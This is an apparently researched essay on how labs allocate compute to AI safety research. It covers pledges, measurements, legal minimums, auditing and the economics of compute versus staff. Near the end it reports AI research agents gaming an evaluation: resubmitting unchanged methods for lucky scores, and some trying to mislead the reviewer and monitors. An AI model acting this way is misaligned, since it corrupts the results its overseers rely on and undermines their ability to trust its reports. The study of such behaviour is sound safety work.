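A lab can promise its safety researchers either a fixed amount of compute, such as 10 million GPU-hours a year, or a fixed share of its total. A fixed amount stays the same as the lab grows, while a fixed share grows with the lab's total and so preserves the safety team's compute relative to the rest of the company's. Preserving that ratio is the most demanding of the three meanings of real value.

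A fixed share doesn't guarantee a number of GPU-hours. If GPU prices rise by 38% and the lab's compute budget stays the same, the lab can buy 28% fewer hours, and a safety team with a fixed share also gets 28% fewer. The team's hours also depend on which compute the share is taken from, because 5% of all the lab's compute is more than 5% of the compute it uses for research.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

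In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), as Gan summarises it. The words "to date" make this a fixed amount. It equalled 20% of OpenAI's compute on the day of the pledge and became a smaller share with every chip the company added. If total compute triples every year, then after $t$ years

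$$\text{share} = \frac{20\%}{3^{t}}$$

The share falls to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. To still have 20% after three years, the safety team would need 27 times its original compute.

Tripling is a realistic assumption. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year, although spending can grow faster or slower than the number of chips. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. Its growth could slow once the top labs use much more of the world's supply, and a fixed amount would then shrink more slowly as a share of the lab's compute.

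"Over four years" can also mean that OpenAI would spread the 20% across the period. Each year's portion would then be 5% of the 2023 total, which is 1.7% of OpenAI's compute after it triples once and 0.6% after it triples twice.

OpenAI probably didn't deliver even the fixed amount. Jan Leike, who co-led the team meant to receive the compute, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Fortune reported the same month, citing anonymous sources familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Their account agrees with Leike's. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year into the four-year commitment.

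### A third of research budgets

In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan also notes. Because this is a continuing share, the funding would grow with the budget. But budgets include salaries, so a lab could reach a third by hiring people without giving them more chips. Work on ethical use would also count, so safety research could receive less than a third.

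### What Anthropic measured

Between 13 and 20 July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI R&D compute for safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of that work.

The denominator leaves out the compute that serves customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. On that basis, safety received about 4% of all the company's compute, worth roughly $360 million. These figures apply one week's share to six months of spending, so they could be quite wrong.

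By the same estimates, six percent of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in the first half of 2025 was about $72 million. If the company had frozen safety spending at that amount, safety's share would have fallen to 1.2% a year later.

Anthropic also looked separately at research that AI agents carried out themselves, and 12% of that compute went to safety. The 12% can't be added to the 6%, because the R&D total already includes the agents' compute. If agents had used half of all R&D compute, their safety work would have made up the full 6%, leaving none for safety research led by people. They presumably used less than half. If they used a quarter, 4% of the remaining R&D compute went to safety.

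Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work used another 10% of R&D compute, counting it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 16% with no change in how the compute was used.

A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety uses 6 of a lab's 100 chips, and the lab then adds 50 chips for a large training run. The safety share falls to 4%, even though the safety team still has the same 6 chips. An average over several months would smooth out these swings. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have independent evaluators monitor these measurements, which would give outsiders more reason to trust them.

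### Staff transfers and a delayed model

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was giving safety work more people and more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalise.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

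Adding people to a safety team doesn't automatically give it more compute. If a team grew from 200 people to 300 and its share of compute stayed the same, each researcher would have a third less to work with. Some of the transferred staff will also secure systems or monitor models, which may reduce risk but isn't research.

The delay could raise the safety share just by reducing the total compute in use, since a training run that hasn't started uses no chips. It would help safety researchers get more done only if they received some of the freed compute or made good use of the extra weeks. Some of the compute may go elsewhere. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work is continuing and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

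Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Amodei wants a law that would make the initial wait 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, with an exception for safety work. Such a law would let safety researchers use the best model in their research before capability researchers could, which a share of compute doesn't do.

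Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A safety team planning a multi-year study therefore can't count on keeping the extra staff.

### Minimum shares set by law

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government require frontier labs to devote minimum shares of their total compute to certain uses. For example, a lab would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

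The safety minimum would start near 5%, low enough to do little harm if a lab spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it towards 25% once the rules seemed to be producing safety research without advancing capabilities too much.

A lab could also meet its minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Even 1% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, that would have paid the compute bills of more than 40 teams like the one in the $10 million example for the same six months.

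| Commitment, measurement or proposal | Share for safety | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Bengio and colleagues' call, 2024 | At least a third, including ethical use | AI R&D budgets |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | AI R&D compute |
| Anthropic, the same week | About 12% | Compute for R&D carried out by AI |
| AI Futures Project's minimum | 25%, starting near 5% | All of a lab's compute |

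AI Futures Project criticizes constant percentages for slowing progress most while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have the extra time later, when the danger is greater and more capable models could help with safety research. It would adjust the minimums as models improve, and it thinks limits on measured risk would be better if governments can run them competently.

IFP, a US think tank, proposes giving labs incentives to shift compute and staff towards safety research or serving customers, but only after automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Waiting avoids tying up compute before anyone needs it, but a safety team that suddenly received five times as many chips would need months to hire people and design experiments. A modest standing share of compute would let the team prepare beforehand.

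### Counting the GPU-hours

Any minimum needs a way to count compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each lab log every job on its chips, along with the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. The lab would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sort the jobs into categories. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

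Converting to a common unit matters because a lab could give its safety team the oldest chips. Suppose half of a lab's chips are H100s and the other half are newer chips that do three times as much work per hour. If the safety team gets half of the H100s, it has 25% of the GPU-hours but only 12.5% of the computing power.

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it advances capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which, by Soni's account, counts work that advances both equally as capability work. A lab could therefore report a lower safety share under Dean and Larsen's method than under Anthropic's for the same research.

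Their example of a disclosure has 64% of compute going to capability R&D, 4% to other R&D, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, 19% to serving customers and 7% to idle chips. The last 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. If all the other R&D is safety research, the same lab could truthfully report several different safety shares:

| What counts as safety | Denominator | Safety share |
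|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | Compute in use | 4.3% |
| Safety research | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | R&D compute plus the classifiers | 11% |

Misuse classifiers and the monitoring of a lab's own agents are operating costs, so they should not count towards the research share. Monitoring also grows with the activity it covers. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time and screened every action before the agent carried it out. If monitoring counted towards a 25% minimum, a lab could get closer to the minimum by running more agents, without increasing its safety research.

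The denominator should also include rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies. For a lab like Anthropic, a share of owned compute would leave out most of the compute it uses.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat. With additional auditing, they argue, the error could fall to about 6% even if a lab tried hard to evade the rules. That might be accurate enough to check a large cut in capability research. But if the 6% refers to total compute, it is larger than the 4% that safety research receives in their example. The method would work better for a 25% minimum, where the true figure would be between 19% and 31%.

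### Who gives up the compute?

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares these two sources over a takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. At the start, capability research has 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. If the lab keeps that split, the period lasts 18 months.

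Suppose the lab raises the safety share to 15%. If the extra 10 percentage points come from compute used to serve customers, each new capability still arrives on the same date, but customers get less service. If they come from capability research, progress slows and safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new level of capability. The lab also spends longer at each level, which adds some risk, and customers wait longer for better models.

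In Gan's baseline, the pace of capability research depends on the square root of its compute:

$$\text{relative pace} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{new research share}}{50\%}}$$

A cut from 50% to 40% therefore removes 20% of the compute but slows research by only about 11%. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.5. The table applies both exponents to larger cuts from Gan's 50%, with research labour held constant. AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would also advance capabilities, by up to as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would. Its minimums therefore correspond to the 10% row.

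| Effective share for capability research | Pace with exponent 0.5 | Pace with exponent 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 63% | 66% |
| 10% | 45% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 35% |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that spending on safety isn't enough unless capability progress also slows. Giving safety a larger share of compute slows that progress only if the compute comes from capability research. If it comes from serving customers, the safety team gets more chips but no extra time.

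Gan compares the options by how much service customers lose. The best choice depends on whether customers can use capability research's 50% of compute once the takeoff period ends and the research no longer needs it. If they can use all of it, their share jumps from 45% to 95%. Taking safety compute from capability research would delay that jump, so customers lose less service if the safety compute comes from their share instead. If they can use none of it, a delay takes little service from them, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research too.

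The switch comes when customers' share after the takeoff period is 63.5%, so customers alone should give up compute if they would receive more than about 37% of what capability research frees up. Anthropic's stock market filing supports both possibilities. The company can move its single pool of compute between uses, but it also warns that its infrastructure could end up poorly suited to its needs.

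The 63.5% threshold depends on how much service the regulator lets customers lose. In the baseline, they can lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. If the regulator allows three times that loss, the threshold passes 100%, so taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers could later use. Each further cut hurts customers more because they have less compute left.

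Gan finds that the answer also flips when capability research starts with more than 64% of a lab's compute, because a lab with that much research compute can give some up with less delay. One frontier lab's accounts for 2026 attribute at least 73% of compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. By that figure, taking compute from capability research would cause less delay. But the 73% may include safety research, monitoring and idle chips, so the lab could be closer to the threshold than it appears.

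The model also estimates how much safety compute could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which in Gan's paper means a permanent loss of human control over AI. If the risk at full speed is 75%, taking safety compute from customers and using more of it early would cut the risk to 51%. If the risk is 25%, the same approach would cut it to 14%. The probability of a catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

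where $H$ is the total hazard over the takeoff period. The hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so it roughly halves in both. The assumed starting risk changes the number of percentage points saved much more than the proportion of the hazard removed.

Gan describes these results as conditional on judgements about risk, so they aren't forecasts. The 75% starting risk comes from an example by AI Futures Project. The 63.5% threshold is the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%, but the halving depends on how well safety research is assumed to work.

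Gan assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute, not the amount. This assumption already favours a fixed share. If the number of GPU-hours mattered instead, a team on a constant share would learn faster each year as the lab grew, and a team on a fixed amount would fall behind less.

Gan also finds that spending more of the safety compute at the beginning is better than keeping a constant share, because safety knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of the takeoff period. But a regulator that has to set a constant share before it knows how safety research works loses little by doing so, unless the research also advances capabilities.

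### Can a lab game the labels?

A lab that has to meet a minimum has a reason to call more of its work safety research. What counts as safety research is often unclear, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more useful to customers. Gan notes that cloud providers can distinguish training from inference, but they would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research.

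AI Futures Project proposes requiring the lab to publish the results and most of the code from work done with its safety compute. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mostly need to check that the lab had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

Publication could make the research less useful, though. A lab won't want to run safety experiments on its most advanced production code if it has to release that code. Its researchers might use an older system, and their results might not apply to the newest one. AI Futures Project would let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, but every exception gives a lab more room to hide capability research.

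Dean and Larsen propose that labs publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. This would probably catch a large mislabelled project. If one used a tenth of the non-capability compute, the chance of missing it in 30 draws would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If a lab split the same work into many small projects, some would still be drawn, but each would look less important, and the descriptions would have to be detailed enough to reveal the work's purpose.

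A lab could also buy capability work from another company, which would keep the compute out of its own log. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs state in their disclosures that they aren't doing this. They want the disclosures to carry legal liability as soon as possible, for example as part of a company's financial reporting. A board that could face penalties for a false figure would have a strong reason to check it.

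Auditors can only check what they're allowed to see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises labs for letting evaluators in but says the labs haven't provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Thezvi also doubts that anyone can design a risk report that a reluctant lab couldn't game. A compute log is easier to check than a written judgement about risk, but an auditor would still have to see what the logged jobs were doing.

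### Can a share waste compute?

Safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models, as Infobae notes in its account of Anthropic's figures. A high minimum share could therefore give researchers more chips than they can use well.

At 25% of Anthropic's compute spending, safety would have received about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, six times the rough $360 million estimate. The whole field has only about 600 technical researchers, so this would come to about $3.7 million each for six months, from one lab. Without many more researchers, some of the money would probably go to experiments that nobody would otherwise think worth running.

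AI agents could use some of the extra compute. The 12% figure suggests that a good deal of Anthropic's safety research already uses them. But people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, so how much compute is useful depends partly on the number of staff.

A gradual rise from 5% would give a lab time to hire researchers and find out how much compute they can use. Waste would also fall if the lab could meet the minimum on average over a year, so that the safety team didn't have to run experiments while it was writing up results. It would fall further if the lab had to offer its team's unused hours to outside researchers, whose work is often limited by access to chips.

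### When the total shrinks

A fixed share does not protect the safety team's compute when the lab's total falls. Suppose a lab has 100 million GPU-hours a year and gives 6 million to safety. If its total falls to 60 million after a bad year, the same 6% provides only 3.6 million. A fixed amount would have given the safety team more.

Long contracts make a sudden fall in a lab's compute less likely. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, for example, secure much of its supply for years. A smaller lab that rents on shorter terms could lose chips much faster.

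Safety compute can also fall while a lab's total compute stays the same. If safety gets a fixed share of R&D compute, it shrinks whenever the lab moves chips from research to customers. At Anthropic, 6% of R&D compute was about 4% of the total in 2026. If a law meant to make AI safer required the company to use 70% of its compute for customers, and the 6% still applied only to R&D, safety research would get at most 1.8% of the total, less than half the 2026 share. AI Futures Project's proposal avoids this because its safety minimum is a share of all compute.

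A lab can combine a share with a floor:

$$\text{safety compute} = \max(\text{share} \times \text{total compute},\ \text{floor})$$

With a 6% share and a floor of 5 million GPU-hours, the safety team in the example would get 6 million hours in the good year and 5 million in the bad one. Its share would rise to 8.3% in the bad year, so customers and capability research would absorb more of the cut. The lab would need to raise the floor as its compute grew. Otherwise, after compute had tripled annually for a few years, the floor would be as small a part of the total as OpenAI's 20% became.

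## When should money move between compute and staff?

A team whose compute gets more expensive can rent fewer chips, employ fewer people, or both. The best choice depends on how easily staff can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). A researcher with fewer GPU-hours can sometimes design a smaller experiment that answers the same question, but some questions need a large experiment.

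Nobody seems to have estimated σ for safety research. The estimates below come from AI research in general, mostly from labs trying to build more capable models.

### The cheapest mix

Economists often describe output with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

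Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ is compute, $L$ is staff and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. When σ is near 0, the team needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra staff add nothing without extra compute. When σ is 1, the function becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, and losing a tenth of the compute reduces output by the same percentage whatever the team's size. When σ is above 1, the team could produce some output with either input alone.

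A team has the cheapest mix when the last dollar it spends on compute adds as much output as the last dollar it spends on staff. If a dollar of compute adds more, the team should move money from staff to compute until the two are equal. With $r$ as the price of compute and $w$ as the cost of staff, the rule gives

$$\frac{\text{spending on compute}}{\text{spending on staff}} = \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

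When compute prices rise, the exponent $1-\sigma$ determines how the split between compute and staff should change. If σ is below 1, compute should take a larger share of spending, because the team can't easily replace it with staff. If σ is 1, its share should stay the same. If σ is above 1, its share should shrink, because staff can replace much of the compute.

### The $10 million team after the price rise

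Suppose $7 million for staff and $3 million for compute was the cheapest mix at the base date. The price of a GPU-hour then rises by 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, and this time the cost of a post doesn't change. A team that keeps every post still has $3 million for compute, but that now buys 1.28 million GPU-hours instead of 1.76 million. The table compares that choice with the mix that is cheapest at the new prices.

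| σ | Compute share in the cheapest mix | Posts | GPU-hours | Output lost in the cheapest mix | Output lost if every post stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 37% | 90% | 1.58M | 10.3% | 27.7% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 95% | 1.43M | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 1.28M | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 24% | 109% | 1.01M | 8.3% | 8.8% |

Among these values, keeping every post is a bad mistake only when σ is near 0. Output then falls by 28%, because more than a quarter of the staff's time has no compute to go with it. Moving money from staff to compute would cut the loss to 10%. At a σ of 0.2, the loss is 13.6% if every post is kept and 10.1% if money is moved. For σ between 0.5 and 2, the cheapest mix gains at most about half a percentage point of output, equivalent to adding less than $60,000 to the $10 million budget. The gain grows as σ rises above 2.

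A team that doesn't know its σ could cut posts and GPU-hours by the same proportion. That loses 10.3% of output whatever σ is, which is never much more than the cheapest mix loses in the table. Keeping every post might reduce the loss by one or two percentage points, but it risks a loss of 28%.

### Estimates of σ in AI research

The main attempt to measure σ comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They wanted to know whether AI systems that did research could keep improving AI without more chips, which also depends on how well labour replaces compute. Their data cover 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Assuming that each lab had chosen the cheapest mix, they estimated

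$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)$$

The slope measures how much more compute per employee the labs used as compute became cheaper relative to pay. It was 2.58, which implies that compute and staff are easy to substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. A lab that doubles both its research compute and the size of its training runs can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that staff can hardly replace frontier experiments.

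The two results differ because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to pay over the decade, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute in both cases, but in the first version they were buying more computation as it became cheaper, and in the second they were paying more for experiments they couldn't do without.

For the example team, the estimates lead to opposite decisions. With a σ of 2.58, it should spend only about 20% of its budget on compute, halve its GPU-hours and employ 14% more people. With a σ near 0, it should raise compute to 37% of its budget and cut a tenth of its staff positions.

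Neither estimate is strong enough to justify a decision like that. The first fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they instead calculated compute prices differently. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below 1, which means compute should take a slightly larger share of spending as its price rises, rather than a smaller one.

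The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

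Headcounts, pay and compute prices are uncertain too. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and much of the pay data comes from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of total pay, but the value of lab employees' shares has risen greatly since 2014. Some labs also get compute through partnerships with cloud companies and may not pay market prices for it.

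If either version applies to safety work, which one fits probably depends on the study. A team looking for a general property of neural networks can often test its ideas on small models, so the first version seems closer. The second seems to fit better when a team has to experiment on models near the frontier, because its experiments get larger as those models do.

Later papers haven't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, citing Whitfill and Wu. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but doesn't model that case. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, but as a plausible simplification, so this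 assumption isn't evidence that σ is low.

Companies with little compute might provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether talent could help such companies compete, and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. If the Chinese companies kept pace by hiring more researchers, that would point to a high σ. But they can also learn from the outputs of stronger models, which would make staff seem a better substitute for compute than they are.

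### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

A dispute in November 2026 also depended on how labour and compute combine. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

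Both numbers are uncertain. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%.

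In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying it saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Tadepalli objected that METR had given AI credit for the effect of extra research compute. He used a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit:

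$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so each extra GPU-hour becomes more valuable. A lab that can buy compute at a constant price should then double its research compute too. The extra labour speeds up progress 1.46 times and the extra compute another 1.37 times, which together double the pace of progress. AI would get 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives AI 44% of the whole speed-up and compute 36%.

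METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out compute for experiments. METR's statement about bottlenecks is compatible with Tadepalli's argument, since a lab that can buy more chips may never run short of them. The disagreement may also be partly about what to credit to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli allows that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the added compute because the chips were worth adding only once AI had arrived.

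The weakest assumption is that compute has a constant price. A lab might have to take extra GPU-hours from paying customers or rent them in a tight market. Barlark reports that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an additional GPU-hour rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Greenblatt's equation gives the same result. If the cost rose that steeply, a lab whose researchers became twice as productive would add only about 23% more compute.

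Greenblatt's exponents are a judgement, and a model of this form assumes that σ is 1. METR (2026) guessed in July that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. That closely matches Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, since 3.5 to the power of 0.55 is about 2, but the guess may not be independent of his model.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity don't settle the value of σ either. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With compute unchanged, that gain in labour would produce nearly a fourfold speed-up under Greenblatt's equation, about twice what METR measured. The employees may have exaggerated. But their estimates could also be accurate if compute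 is the constraint, because with the same weights and a σ of 0.5, the same gain would produce only a twofold speed-up.

Earlier reports suggest that exaggeration is at least part of the explanation. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's staff put their gain from an earlier model, Mythos, at about four times, while Greenblatt estimated 1.6. It also cites a METR study that found software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called a true fourfold gain very unlikely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

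None of this measures safety research, so applying it directly could mislead a funder. When σ is 1, the exponents are also the best spending shares, so under Greenblatt's model the example team should spend 45% of its budget on compute instead of 30%. If the model fitted the team's work, moving $1.5 million from staff to compute would raise output by about 5%. But if the team did mostly theory, the same move would cut staff to pay for compute it hardly needs.

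METR's view of bottlenecks also doesn't apply to a nonprofit. Anthropic can buy more compute or move it from customers to research, but a nonprofit on a fixed budget can add GPU-hours only by spending less on something else, usually staff.

### When researcher pay rises too

The best split between compute and staff depends on their relative prices. If the cost of a post had also risen by 38%, the best mix would stay the same, and the team would lose 28% of its output whatever its σ.

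Staff account for 70% of this team's spending, so a given percentage rise in pay adds more to its total costs than the same rise in compute prices. A 16% rise in the cost of employing them would add about $1.15 million, as much as the 38% rise in compute costs. The labs compete for many of the same researchers and can offer them shares, which a nonprofit can't. A funder that tracks GPU rental prices closely but assumes salaries will rise 3% or 4% could therefore miss the larger risk.

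Salaries can also understate what another researcher costs. Suppose a team has 28 people at $250,000 each, and the only good candidate wants $275,000. If the team has to raise everyone else's pay to match, the hire costs $975,000 in the first year. The rule about the last dollar should use this figure instead of the average salary, and compute then looks like much better value.

### Slow hiring and fixed contracts

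GPU prices can change much faster than a team can change its staff. For example, B200 rental prices fell sharply in June 2026, in less time than most employers need to fill a job. A team that had laid off a researcher to pay the May price would have regretted it by midsummer, and would then have had to recruit and train a replacement.

If σ is between 0.5 and 2, the example team would gain less than $60,000 a year by moving to the cheapest mix. Replacing one experienced researcher could easily cost more than that, so the team would do better to keep its posts until someone leaves, then decide whether to refill the post or rent more chips. If σ is near 0, a team that waits forgoes nearly a quarter more output for as long as its staff have too little compute. One sign of this is finished experiment code that sits for weeks without chips to run it.

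Compute contracts limit a team's ability to change its compute spending. If some of its reserved chips are idle, another GPU-hour costs nothing extra, and spare money is probably best spent on a person who can use them. If all the chips are busy, another GPU-hour costs that day's price, which may be well above the contract rate. A sensible time to reconsider the split between compute and staff is a few months before the contract ends, while the team can still change both.

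Compute is hard to cut in small steps. If an experiment needs 64 connected chips, a team that cuts its cluster from 64 to 58 can no longer run it. The same can be true of staff, because three researchers may depend on one engineer to run the cluster.

### Agents that turn compute into research labour

With AI agents, a team can now buy some research labour by the token, so compute and staff are no longer fully separate expenses. The best evidence for this in safety research comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026).

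The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, the agents had to find a training method that would reduce the failure in a small open-weight model. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 and received a score.

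The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed on any of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.

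The agents improved scores on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, the methods reduced nearly all the failures.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

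Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between researchers and agents as a direct contest. The researchers had one attempt and saw no results, while the agents learned from each score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, but that may be due more to the lack of a second attempt than to the researchers' ability.

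An agent cost about $4 an hour in model access, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. The gap in total cost is much smaller. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 H200-hours, or about $400 at Nebius' October price. That brings one failed attempt to nearly $1,400, before the cost of scoring the methods and checking the agents' code. One untested human idea cost at most $1,200, so the agents produced 150 tested methods for slightly more money.

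Those savings depend on cheap experiments. If each test took 1,000 GPU-hours, as one on a much larger model might, 150 tests would cost about $350,000 at $2.35 an hour, compared with $960 for the agents. Chen and colleagues expect a related problem with harder failures, which may appear only after an agent has worked for days and may take many long runs to study. Agents would then produce more ideas than the available compute could test.

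A smaller experiment suggests the approach can work on production models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, testing over 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study.

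Researchers already knew how to score all ten, but much safety research has no such score. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but some tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation itself.

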